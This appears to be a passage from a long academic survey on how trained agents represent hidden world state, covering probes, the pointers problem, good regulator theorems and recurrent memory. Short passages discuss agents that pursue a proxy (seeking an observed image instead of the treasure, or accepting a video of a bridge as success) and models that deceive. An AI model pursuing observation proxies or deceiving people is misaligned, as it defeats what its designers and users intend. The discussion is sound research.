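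The main objection to constancy is that we can still describe the representation in terms of nearby stimuli if we use a long enough list. Perhaps the perceived size of the ball represents "this retinal image, or that one, or that one", and the maze-runner's value means "an 'up' sign, or a sound from above". Schulte replies that the content is the most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. Garson finds this plausible but ad hoc, and prefers an older reply from Fred Dretske. A kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound may later learn to recognise them by smell. Since the rat can keep adding new signs of the snake, no fixed list of stimuli gives the content of its representation. *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (Schulte 2022) defends the original proposal against Garson.

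Dretske's reply suggests an experiment in which the corridor floor turns blue when the treasure is up and green when it is down. After the agent has had a chance to learn the connection, the experimenter removes the sign. If the floor colour now sets the same internal value that the sign used to set, and the agent turns accordingly, then the value responds to more than the original stimuli.

A critic could still list whole histories, including the ones in which the agent learned about the floor, instead of saying "the treasure is probably up". Nothing rules out the list, just as nothing rules out restating a goal about the world in terms of histories. But "the treasure is probably up" is shorter, and it lets us predict which new histories will belong on the list.

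### Acting on the value, including when it is wrong

A network can carry information that doesn't affect its behaviour. To test whether a network uses its information about a property, Harding proposes editing the activations so that they carry less information about that property while leaving other information roughly unchanged. Nobody knows exactly how the rest of the network decodes the activations, so the investigator trains several plausible probes to read the property and checks that the edit makes all of them less certain. Investigators usually choose small, linear probes because a powerful probe might extract information in a way the network could not.

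The network's performance should then get worse in the expected way. Harding discusses a language model that has to continue "the man with the children". If an edit removes the information that the subject is singular, the probabilities of "is" and "are" should move from 99% and 1% towards 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has changed something else. In the maze, erasing the treasure's side should leave the agent walking normally to the junction but turning towards the treasure only half the time, which lowers its expected reward from 3.18 to 1.95. If the agent stops in the middle of the corridor, its reward falls further, but that is only weak evidence that it was using the treasure's side.

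Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the expected effect is harder to specify for beliefs than for grammar. A model whose goal is to tell the truth and a model whose goal is to deceive will both do better with true beliefs, but they will produce different statements. An agent whose goal was to avoid the treasure would use the same 0.8 to turn downward. So testing whether an agent uses a belief also requires some assumption about its goal.

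Harding proposes testing for error by moving the activations towards the truth in cases where the network fails. In the maze, the sign points to the empty arm in one episode in five. If the agent fails there because its value favours the wrong side, correcting the value should make it turn towards the treasure. Harding notes that philosophers disagree about whether misleading circumstances count as misrepresentation when nothing inside the system has malfunctioned. The maze raises a related problem, because a belief of 0.8 is what the evidence supports even when the treasure is in the other arm. A clearer case of error would be a network that reads "up" but has a value of 0.2 by the time it reaches the junction because something disturbed its memory.

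Not everyone treats misrepresentation as a separate criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's information and use criteria but leaves out misrepresentation, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a particular task. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the criterion redundant for their purposes, since anything that represents truth can assign a claim the wrong truth value.

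For hidden state, however, the criterion is useful because it helps distinguish a belief about the treasure from a record of the sign. If the agent reads "up" and then glimpses the treasure in the lower arm, a belief about the treasure should change, but an accurate record of the sign should stay the same because the sign did point up.

An agent can also be wrong about the variable and still succeed at the task. In Burge's example, a predator detector that goes off too often might benefit an animal if the false alarms made the animal stronger and more agile. Similarly, a maze-runner that misremembers a misleading sign will find the treasure by luck. So to detect errors, an investigator should check whether the agent's turn follows the mistaken value, regardless of the reward.

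### The right variable, in unfamiliar conditions

Even if we agree that the toad's brain cells represent something about the worm, we may disagree about which property they represent, such as being a worm, being food, or being a small elongated object that moves in a certain way. Garson calls this the vertical problem, to distinguish it from the problem of distance.

A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski, described in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, shows how to separate such candidates. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation lets some of them detect red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Ruth Millikan's theory implies that the brain state that red triggers in the kimu represents the absence of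 snorf, because that is what helped them survive. Pietroski suggests planting a red flag among a crowd of snorf, which the kimu will then eagerly join. Whatever the brain state means, we should not rely on it to keep the kimu away from snorf.

The relevance standard requires the same kind of separation. If the treasure's arm was always brightly lit in training, the investigator should light the other arm instead and see whether the value follows the treasure or the light.

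To have a goal about a hidden variable, an agent needs to predict the variable's future value as well as represent its current one. Suppose the upper arm is locked, but a lever at the junction moves the treasure from whichever arm it is in to the other. After an "up" sign, the lower arm has a 0.2 chance of containing the treasure if the agent leaves the lever alone and a 0.8 chance if it pulls it. The agent has to work out the 0.8 before it acts to see that pulling the lever is worthwhile. A network that updates its estimate of the treasure's location only after the treasure has moved represents the current state well, but lacks the prediction it needs for this choice.

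Probes, like agents, can fail on cases unlike those they were trained on. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes by Azaria and Mitchell that used a language model's activations to classify sentences as true or false with high accuracy. The sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected something that coincided with truth in the original sentences but not reliably in the negated ones.

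A probe can fail even when the network still represents the variable. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements can differ even between closely related types of statement. Herrmann and Levinstein take this as weak evidence against a uniform representation of truth, but accept that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way that current methods would miss. If a probe stops working in a very long corridor but the agent still turns the right way, the network most likely now stores the treasure's side in a different form. If the agent's turns also become random, the network has probably lost the information.

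### The pointers problem

So far the investigator has chosen the variable and looked for it in the network. But an agent's goal may depend on a variable that exists only in its own model. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth considers an idealised expected-utility maximiser whose utility depends mostly on latent variables, which it infers rather than observes directly. One example is whether a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily.

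A latent variable in an agent's model may correspond to nothing in the world. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy the wish. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in someone else's model of it, correspond to an agent's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

A trained network could raise the same problem without representing anything nonexistent, such as ghosts. Suppose again that the treasure was always in the lit arm during training, and that the network learned a single variable for "the good arm". When the treasure is in one arm and the light is in the other, there may be no fact about which of the two the variable stood for. A probe for the treasure's side will then give mixed results, and an investigator might conclude that the agent has no goal about the world. But the agent may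 be tracking what it cares about quite well, using categories that differ from the investigator's.

Abram Demski distinguishes between using a latent variable as a convenient summary and using it as a commitment to the existence of something. We talk about depression as if it were a hidden cause of various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. A person may want to be rid of depression under either view. Someone with a detailed model of the symptoms and no variable called "depression" might understand the person's condition better than the person does. On Demski's account, this modeller's judgements must track the truth as the person understands it. Agreeing with the person's own estimates is not enough, since the modeller could achieve that by deceiving the person.

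Wentworth's agent also shows that an agent can have a goal without constantly thinking about everything the goal concerns. The agent computes parts of its model only when it needs them, so it can care about people it has never thought about. It needs to know how its actions would change the things it values, and can ignore anything those actions don't affect. The six standards should therefore apply only when a variable matters to a choice. A maze-runner that cares about treasure in general doesn't need a belief about a second maze it can never enter.

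### Tracking without valuing

An agent can meet all six standards and still want only to see the treasure image. To predict whether it will receive the image in the upper arm, it needs a belief about where the treasure is. That belief should survive the walk along the corridor, respond to different kinds of evidence, and determine the agent's turn. It can be mistaken, and it should take account of the lever. The agent nevertheless prefers the picture room, where it is certain to receive the image. So representing hidden state is at most necessary for having a world-directed goal. (Some would deny even that, since a thermostat seems to aim at a room temperature with hardly any representation at all.)

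In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski describes a design that separates the two abilities. One part of the system learns a model of the world only by trying to predict well. A separate classifier learns the goal from labelled examples, such as successful and unsuccessful attempts to build a bridge, and takes the model's state as input instead of the observations. Such a system could reject a plan to play itself a video of a bridge, even if no training example included a video, because the plan doesn't involve building a bridge. If the classifier took predicted observations as input instead, the system might accept the plan.

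The classifier can also pick out the wrong part of the model. Demski notes that "what the human labellers marked as building a bridge" will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended goal. Adding negative examples doesn't help, because nobody can label the same example both positive and negative. This mistaken goal is still about the world rather than the system's observations, so a system can have a goal about the world that isn't the one the designer wanted.

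An agent's training history may not settle what it values. On David Papineau's theory, which the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia entry also covers, a desire is for the effect that past selection favoured it for producing. If the developer rewarded the agent for its position, this suggests that the agent desires to be at the treasure. But an agent with that history might still have learned to seek the image, and it would then go to the picture room, just as the kimu would go to the red flag.

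The agent's ranking of outcomes has to depend on its estimate of the hidden variable, even when the history and the observations it expects stay the same. One way to test this is to edit the agent to believe that the picture room contains real treasure, since the edit doesn't change the image it expects to see there.

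## Theorems on what a competent agent must represent

We can sometimes prove that an agent must have certain information without looking inside it, because no agent could perform as well without that information. If such arguments worked for hidden state in general, an investigator could learn a good deal about an agent's representations from its test results alone. How much we can prove this way depends on the tasks, especially on whether they concern the state of the world or the agent's observations.

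### The belief state is enough, but often more than enough

The classical result is that the belief state is sufficient for optimal action. Kaelbling and colleagues rely on it when they treat the belief as a complete summary of the past, and the reason is short. Let $\sigma$ be a plan for the rest of the episode, including how to respond to later observations. Once we know the current state, the past makes no further difference to how the plan turns out. The expected reward of the plan after history $h$ is therefore

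$$V(\sigma \mid h) = \sum_{s} b_h(s)\, V(\sigma \mid s)$$

where $b_h$ is the belief state after $h$. If two histories lead to the same belief state, every plan has the same value after both, so the same plan is best.

This proves that an optimal agent could choose its actions using only its belief state, but not that it must have one. In the maze with the 80% sign, a single bit recording which arm is more likely is enough, because the agent should turn up whether it gives the upper arm a probability of 0.8 or 0.94. In general, each plan is best over a region of beliefs, and the agent needs to know only which region its belief is in. *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1996), the report that preceded their 1998 paper, shows that one can sometimes turn the solution of a POMDP into a controller with finite memory.

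Some tasks require no memory. Cifuentes describes an environment with three states, the first two of which look the same. To get from the first to the third, the agent has to take one action in the first state and a different one in the second. A deterministic memoryless policy never reaches the third state, because it takes the same action in the first two. An agent that picks its actions at random always gets there eventually, without tracking which state it is in.

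*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) claims that, because the true state is generally hidden, competent behaviour "requires an internal belief over possible states". The random agent is a counterexample if competence means reaching the third state eventually, but memory becomes useful if the agent has to reach it quickly. So any claim about what competence requires has to specify the tasks.

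### Regulators and doorstops

An early attempt at such a claim is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their regulator chooses an output in response to the state of a system, and the state and output together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the outcome's entropy. They prove that if a good regulator has no unnecessary randomness, its output is a function of the system's state, and they call such a regulator a model of the system.

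This is a very weak sense of "model". As *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out, the proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that just copied the state to its output would count as a model. A regulator that ignored the state could also count, because the theorem allows its output to be a constant function of the state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, both make this objection. If both arms of the maze contained treasure, an agent that always went up would be a perfect regulator, and its constant policy would count as a model of the maze.

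Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general result that allows for hidden state. An observer chooses which joint states of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good joint states that the agent and environment never leave once inside. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can accompany it within that set, and interprets the agent as believing that one of them is the actual state. Because the agent and environment never leave the set, these beliefs always update consistently with what the agent does and senses, although the agent may forget things.

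The theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief the observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change in detailed ways as clues came in. They also stress that the attributed beliefs depend partly on the observer, who could have chosen a different interpretation. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular network is more like the detective or the doorstop.

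*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gets a stronger conclusion by making the regulator face many different decisions. The regulator stores something from a first round of information, and a second round determines which "game" it has to play. If two first-round observations support different beliefs about the system, they call for different play in at least one game. An optimal regulator must therefore store something different for each observation, or it would play that game wrongly after one of them. If it also stores as little as possible, it stores the same thing whenever the beliefs are the same. Its memory then contains exactly the information in the belief state, though the encoding may differ.

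The maze with a guaranteed prize at a third exit becomes such a set of games if the agent learns the prize's value only on arrival. If the prize could be worth anything from nothing to the full value of the treasure, any difference in belief would change the best choice for some prize value, so the agent would need more than a single bit.

Trained networks may store far more than they need, so the condition of minimal memory is unrealistic for them. But the argument that the regulator must distinguish between different beliefs doesn't use that condition. The condition is used only to argue that the regulator merges histories that lead to the same belief.

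### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know about how its environment works. Their agent takes a goal as input, follows a deterministic policy and sees the environment's full state. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities are fixed. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice among several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent must succeed with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best achievable probability, where $\delta$ is the agent's regret as a fraction of that best probability.

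The proof gives a method for inferring transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the lever that moves the treasure between the arms sometimes jams, and works with probability 0.7 when the treasure is in the upper arm. We let the agent see everything and give it a goal it can satisfy in either of two ways: in the next ten pulls made with the treasure in the upper arm, the lever must work either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two. It then makes the pulls, returning the treasure to the upper arm whenever it has moved.

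With $r = 6$, "at most six" has a probability of 0.35, so an optimal agent commits to "more than six". With $r = 7$, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches to that. It switches at the median number of successes, which is 7 if the lever's reliability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. We can therefore infer the lever's reliability to within about 0.05 from where the agent switches, without ever watching the agent pull the lever.

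An imperfect agent gives a blurrier answer. If its regret can be as high as 0.4, it might still choose "more than seven" at $r = 7$, since 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. It could not make the corresponding mistake at $r = 6$ or $r = 8$, where the better option is further ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

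For $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and no regret, the bound is 0.1. If the agent achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate, the bound doubles to 0.2, but increasing the goal depth $n$ to 201 brings it back to 0.1. So even an agent that usually fails must represent the probabilities accurately if it consistently achieves that fraction on deep enough goals. The bound is less useful for rare events, since with $P = 0.01$, $n = 51$ and no regret it is 0.02, twice the probability itself.

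The requirement does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. To reach a state immediately, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot, in general, recover anything about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for such goals.

They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of the agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem that needs only low average regret and allows agents that choose at random, which helps explain why the method still worked.

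The number of goals can also be much smaller than the theorem suggests. Richens and colleagues' proof uses only a small subset of the goals up to depth $n$, and Cifuentes shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough. Suppose an optimal agent must choose between the lever working three times in a row and the lever failing once. At a reliability of 0.7, these have probabilities of 0.343 and 0.3, so it chooses the first. If the first option is changed to four successes in a row, its probability drops to 0.24 and the agent chooses the failure. From these two choices, we can infer that the lever's reliability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

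In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to requiring the same level of success at every goal. They prove that if a deterministic agent is suboptimal and acts only on the current state and its goal, then its success will fall below any fixed fraction of the best achievable on some sufficiently deep goal. They instead estimate one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition. For $n = 51$ and no regret, their error bound is about 0.01. It rises to about 0.04 for $P = 0.5$ and a regret of 0.1.

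This allows for an agent that knows the lever well but has badly wrong expectations about the corridor. For transitions that don't pass the test, Lu and colleagues prove that any model built from the agent's behaviour will differ non-trivially from the true dynamics. Their procedure takes the true probability of a transition as an input, so an investigator can use it to check whether an agent is right about that transition, but not to find an unknown probability.

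All these methods assume that the agent is trying to achieve the goal it has been given. They infer the agent's model from a known goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a known model. If we know neither, we face the same ambiguity as in the picture room. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is nearly optimal according to its own model, which may be mistaken. The same method then recovers the agent's model. For example, if a lever works 70% of the time but the agent thinks it works 90% of the time, the agent would switch at the point that fits 90%.

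### An agent that sees nothing

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about hidden variables when it can't see the full state. Cifuentes gives one answer by keeping the goals about true states while limiting what the agent observes. The theorem still holds for both deterministic and randomizing agents if their regret is below one half. It must fail at one half because an agent that flips a coin between two incompatible options always gets at least half of the best achievable success. For $P = 0.5$, 50 trials and no regret, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.11.

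The result holds even if the agent receives the same observation in every state. Suppose such an agent is in the maze with the unreliable lever, has the same goal about ten pulls, and wanders at random after its first action. Because it has unlimited time and every state is reachable from every other, it will eventually have pulled the lever ten times with the treasure in the upper arm. It doesn't know when this happens, but the lever still works 70% of the time. Random wandering is therefore as good as any other policy for this goal, and the only decision that matters is the first action, which commits the agent to "at most $r$" or "more than $r$". To choose correctly for every $r$, the agent has to know how reliable the lever is.

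The agent can therefore achieve its goal without ever finding out. It must have accurate information about how its world works, but it has no way of tracking where the treasure is. These are different kinds of knowledge, since someone could know exactly how often a lever jams and have no idea what position it is in. Richens and colleagues' theorem and Cifuentes's extension concern only the first kind. The 0.8 that an agent should carry along the corridor is the second kind, and neither theorem implies that any agent has it.

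The result changes when the goals concern only observations. A blind agent always receives the same observation, so the lever cannot affect whether such a goal is satisfied. The agent can therefore be optimal at every such goal without knowing anything about the lever. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities one could recover in less extreme cases. For instance, if the agent could see the treasure move, it would need to know the lever's reliability to bet well on what it will see.

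This asymmetry matters for any argument that infers world-directed goals from competence. If an agent achieves many goals about the state of the world, we can infer that it knows how the relevant parts of the world work. But somebody with access to the true state has to judge whether it achieved them. A developer training an agent in a simulator has that access, and can base the reward on the treasure's actual position. If the reward depends only on what the agent observes, we can infer at most that a successful agent can predict its observations. An investigator who assumes that an agent is good at goals about the world, and concludes from this that it models the world, has already assumed much of the conclusion.

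Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. Random wandering is optimal only because delay isn't penalized. With a time penalty, the best achievable success would also depend on how fast the agent could find the lever, so its first action would no longer reflect the lever's reliability alone. But the agent would also have a reason to keep track of where it was.

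### Bets on future observations

Nayebi's results under partial observation come closer to the question of hidden state, because they concern what an agent must remember. The goals in these results are about observations. A test $T$ is a sequence of actions and a set of possible outcomes, each a sequence of observations that follows the actions. After history $h$, the test succeeds with probability $p_T(h)$. In the version of the maze where the agent receives an image of the treasure on reaching it, one test is to walk to the junction, turn up and see whether the image appears. Halfway along the corridor, this test succeeds with probability 0.8 if the sign pointed up and 0.2 if it pointed down.

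The agent bets on whether the test will succeed. It reports its bet through a separate channel that doesn't affect the environment, and the actions in the test are then carried out. The test's margin $m$ is the distance of $p_T(h)$ from one half, so here it is 0.3. If the agent puts probability $w$ on the worse bet, its regret is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

An agent that always makes the worse bet in the maze wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, so its regret is 0.75, which matches the formula. When the margin is close to zero, betting badly adds little regret, so low regret is informative only about tests whose odds are far from even.

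Suppose the agent's memory is the same after two histories that end in the same observation. It must then bet the same way after both. If it bets on success with probability $x$, it makes the worse bet with probability $1 - x$ after an "up" sign and with probability $x$ after a "down" sign. These two probabilities add up to 1 for any $x$, so the agent can't avoid regret by hedging.

The memory theorem generalises this. The evaluation draws pairs of histories with the same last observation, together with tests. Let $q$ be the probability of drawing a pair that the agent's memory treats as the same, along with a test that has a probability of at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ after one history and at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ after the other. Then

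$$\text{average regret} \;\ge\; \frac{q\, c(\gamma)}{2}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$, $c(\gamma)$ is 0.75, so if $q = 0.4$, regret is at least 0.15. This case would apply to an agent that forgets the sign if 40% of the evaluation consisted of pairs with opposite signs and a bet on the treasure image, and the other 60% consisted of bets it could win without remembering the sign. If the whole evaluation depended on the sign, the lower bound on regret would be 0.375. An agent that guesses has exactly this regret, because it wins half its bets when it could win 80%.

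We can also use the theorem to bound $q$ from an agent's regret. If the average regret is 0.05, then $q$ can be at most about 0.13. The agent may still confuse some histories that differ in this way, but they can't come up often in the evaluation. This limit on aliasing holds for any architecture.

Nayebi also guards against the constant policies that spoil the good regulator theorem. If nearly every test succeeded, an agent that always bet on success would have low regret without remembering anything. Nayebi therefore calls an evaluation informative only if the agent often faces both tests that will probably succeed and tests that will probably fail. The memory theorem already includes this requirement, because each test that counts towards $q$ requires opposite bets after the two histories.

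These bets can't show how confident an agent should be. An agent that has read "up" twice and one that has read it once will both bet on the treasure image appearing in the upper arm. Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows that adding more tests of the same kind doesn't always help. In its example, the environment starts in one of two hidden states that look the same, with probabilities $r$ and $1 - r$. Whatever the agent does, the first state then always produces the observation 0 and the second always produces 1. If $r$ is more than one half, the best strategy on any test is to bet as if zeros will follow. The bets are therefore the same for $r = 0.6$ and $r = 0.9$, even though the correct predictions are very different.

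To recover the probability itself, Nayebi lets the agent choose between the test and a lottery with a known chance $\lambda$ of winning. An agent that believes 0.8 should prefer the test to a 75% lottery but not to an 85% lottery. With ten lotteries at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, it will choose the test eight times, so we estimate its probability as 0.8. This works in the same way as the guaranteed prize at the third exit. The theorem says that with $K$ lotteries, the mean squared error of these estimates is at most

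$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. An average regret of just 0.01 raises that limit to 0.15, which is more than the difference between 0.8 and 0.94. To tell those two beliefs apart reliably, an investigator would need an agent that was very close to optimal, or would have to rely on its doing better than the bound guarantees.

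### Predictions that different worlds share

What Nayebi's theorems require is a predictive state, or at least the parts of it that the tests cover. A predictive state gives the probability of success for each test, given the history. An agent with the correct belief state can calculate it:

$$p_T(h) = \sum_{s} b_h(s)\, P(W \mid s, \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the test's sequence of actions and $W$ is its set of successful outcomes. An agent can also store and update the predictions directly, without representing hidden states. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman and Sutton, 2001) shows that, for any system, the agent needs to store no more predictions than there are states in the system's smallest POMDP. It can calculate all the others as linear combinations of these.

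The predictive state may be the same in two worlds with very different hidden states. In the first world, the treasure is placed in one of the arms before the episode begins, and the sign is right 80% of the time. In the second, there is no treasure until the agent first enters an arm. A mechanism then puts the treasure in the arm the sign indicated 80% of the time, and in the other arm otherwise. No sequence of actions and observations would let the agent tell these worlds apart. Halfway along the corridor, it should make the same predictions in both, although the treasure has a location only in the first.

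A goal can still distinguish the two worlds. "The treasure should be in the upper arm while nobody is in the maze" could be satisfied in the first world but never in the second. So low regret on Nayebi's bets can't show that an agent represents what such a goal is about. At most it shows that the agent has the predictions that a treasure in the maze would support. One could argue that its predictions are about the treasure because the agent was trained in the first world, but that is a claim about what gives a representation its content, and the bets don't establish it.

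I'd be wary of making too much of the second world, which I had to rig so that it would leave no trace.

In most environments, hidden objects eventually affect something the agent could observe, so the predictive state for a rich enough set of tests will include those effects.

### Agents with one task

Most of these theorems concern agents that accept many goals, and they apply only to the goals an evaluation includes. As Nayebi notes, no theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Many trained agents have only one task. The maze-runner, for example, makes only one decision that depends on the sign, so it effectively faces a single bet. If it earns more than 1.95 on average, it must carry some information from the sign to the junction, but its task doesn't require it to distinguish 0.8 from 0.94.

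In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure how much a policy for one task reveals about a fully observed environment. They start with a uniform prior over all possible transition probabilities. Learning which deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal for a given reward then provides exactly $n \log m$ bits of information about the environment, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. The proof shows that each of the $m^n$ possible policies is optimal in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is optimal rules out all but $1/m^n$ of them.

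For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description would need 1,900 independent probabilities. The 46 bits are exactly the information needed to write the policy as a table with one action per state, so a lookup table satisfies the theorem. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes inside an agent.

The same gap between information and representation affects the results for general agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy encodes a model of its environment, but they say this doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. An agent could simply store the right first action for each goal about the lever. We could work out the lever's reliability, 0.7, from the goals at which the stored action changes, but no part of the agent need represent that number or use it to choose.

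The proofs need so few goals that a table could hold all the answers. But a general agent handles an enormous number of goals, and one could argue that a network of limited size can't store a separate answer for each, so it must calculate them from something more compact. This is an additional argument about how networks compress what they learn. It is plausible, and probably the best reason to expect capable agents to have internal models.

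Nayebi's memory theorem has a similar limitation. It defines memory as any function of the history that determines the agent's bets, and the complete history is one such function. An agent that stored all its observations and actions would never alias two histories, but it might not work out where the treasure probably is until it had to turn. Under the six standards, low regret on these bets shows that the agent has information about what it will observe and uses it. It doesn't show that different kinds of evidence for the same belief produce the same internal value, or that any such value exists while the agent is still in the corridor.

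## Probing recurrent agents

An agent with low regret on Nayebi's bets must carry information from the sign to the junction, but it could store that information in almost any form. Researchers who wanted to know what form it takes in trained agents have mostly looked at recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its history one step at a time and passes a list of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. (Machine-learning papers call these numbers the network's "hidden state", which is a different thing from the hidden state of the environment.)

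### How a memory can hold a belief

Lambrechts and colleagues point out that a recurrent network updates its memory $m$ in the same way as Bayes' rule updates a belief $b$:

$$m_t = u(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad b_t = f(b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Each new value depends only on the previous value, the last action and the new observation. The environment fixes $f$, while training adjusts $u$. Training could therefore make $u$ perform the same update as $f$, but this is not guaranteed.

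In the maze with the 80% sign, this work needs only one memory cell that can add and hold its value. The cell can store the logarithm of the odds that the treasure is up. Each "up" reading multiplies the odds by four, so it adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the stored number. A "down" reading subtracts the same amount, and a "corridor" observation changes nothing. After two "up" readings the number is 2.77, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94.

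Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this example. A linear memory multiplies its old contents by a matrix and adds a term computed from the latest input. Such memories are quick to train and do well on partially observable benchmarks, which is puzzling because Bayes' rule isn't linear. To explain it, Zhao and colleagues take the logarithm of the belief before normalising it:

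$$w_t = \log\big(T \exp(w_{t-1})\big) + \log O(o_t \mid \cdot)$$

The new evidence is added, so only the transition matrix $T$ can make the update nonlinear, by mixing the probabilities of different states. If each state leads with certainty to one state, and no two lead to the same one, $T$ only reorders the entries of the belief. Taking logarithms before or after reordering gives the same result, so a linear memory with one number per state can reproduce $w_t$ exactly.

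This no longer holds when the hidden state can change at random. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the tiger problem in which the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 at every step. An agent that is 80% sure where the tiger is should be only 74% sure one step later, so its log-odds fall by about a quarter, from 1.39 to 1.05. An agent that is 99% sure should drop to 89%, which cuts its log-odds by more than half, so no single multiplier produces both changes.

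A linear memory can still come close if random transitions are rare. Zhao and colleagues construct one that gradually discounts old evidence. If random transitions have a probability of order $\varepsilon$, its best guess about the state is wrong at a rate of order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same order that exact Bayesian updating achieves. This guarantee doesn't cover the agent's confidence, so it wouldn't help an agent that has to distinguish a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.94. The proofs also show only what a memory could do. They require an input term that is unusual for a neural network, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how well standard networks can learn it.

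### Measuring beliefs in the maze

Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks by Q-learning to see what training produces. For each action, the network estimates the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. They tried five memory cell designs, including the LSTM that Bakker had used and the simpler, related GRU, and trained each four times.

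During training, they repeatedly estimated the mutual information between the memory and the correct belief, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the belief one would lose by learning the memory. To do this, they trained a separate network to distinguish between pairs of memory and belief that came from the same history and mismatched pairs. The better the network can tell them apart, the more information about the belief the memory must contain. Unlike a linear probe, this method can detect any kind of dependence, so one can infer little from a high score about how the memory stores the belief.

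In the maze with a corridor of length 50 and a reliable sign, the correct belief always assigns probability 1 to the true state. The 102 states are equally common under the best policy, so the memory can hold at most $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. The current observation provides only about 0.3 bits because it is nearly always "corridor". No network whose memory held less than 5 bits earned the maximal return.

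Most of these bits describe the agent's position. The 102 states combine 51 positions with two possible sides for the treasure, so position accounts for 5.67 bits and the treasure's side for one. A network that always encoded its position but retained nothing from the sign would have 5.67 bits, which is more than 5, and would still choose the wrong arm half the time. The figure of 6.5 is more informative because position can't account for all of it. On this estimate, the best networks had at least 0.83 bits about the treasure's side.

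The networks probably tracked their position because of the training method. An agent can tell when to turn by observing "junction", so the best action doesn't depend on how far it has walked, but the values the networks were trained to estimate do. With a discount factor of 0.98, a treasure worth 4 at the junction is worth only 1.46 at the start of the corridor, and the value rises by about 2% with every step. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that Q-learning usually requires more information from the history than acting optimally does. They expect similar results for networks trained to output actions directly, but they didn't test any.

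Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the experiment in a maze twice as long, in one where 30% of moves went in a random direction, and in Mountain Hike, an environment where the agent crosses a hilly map towards a summit. The agent observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude, and its moves are slightly noisy too. In a harder version, it also starts facing a random direction that it can't observe. Exact beliefs are intractable on a continuous map, so they approximated them with a particle filter. The filter keeps a large set of guesses about the agent's state, moves each guess according to the agent's action, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest altitude reading.

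| Environment | Least information among the best policies | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation with return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, length 50 | 5 bits | 0.82 | 0.64 |
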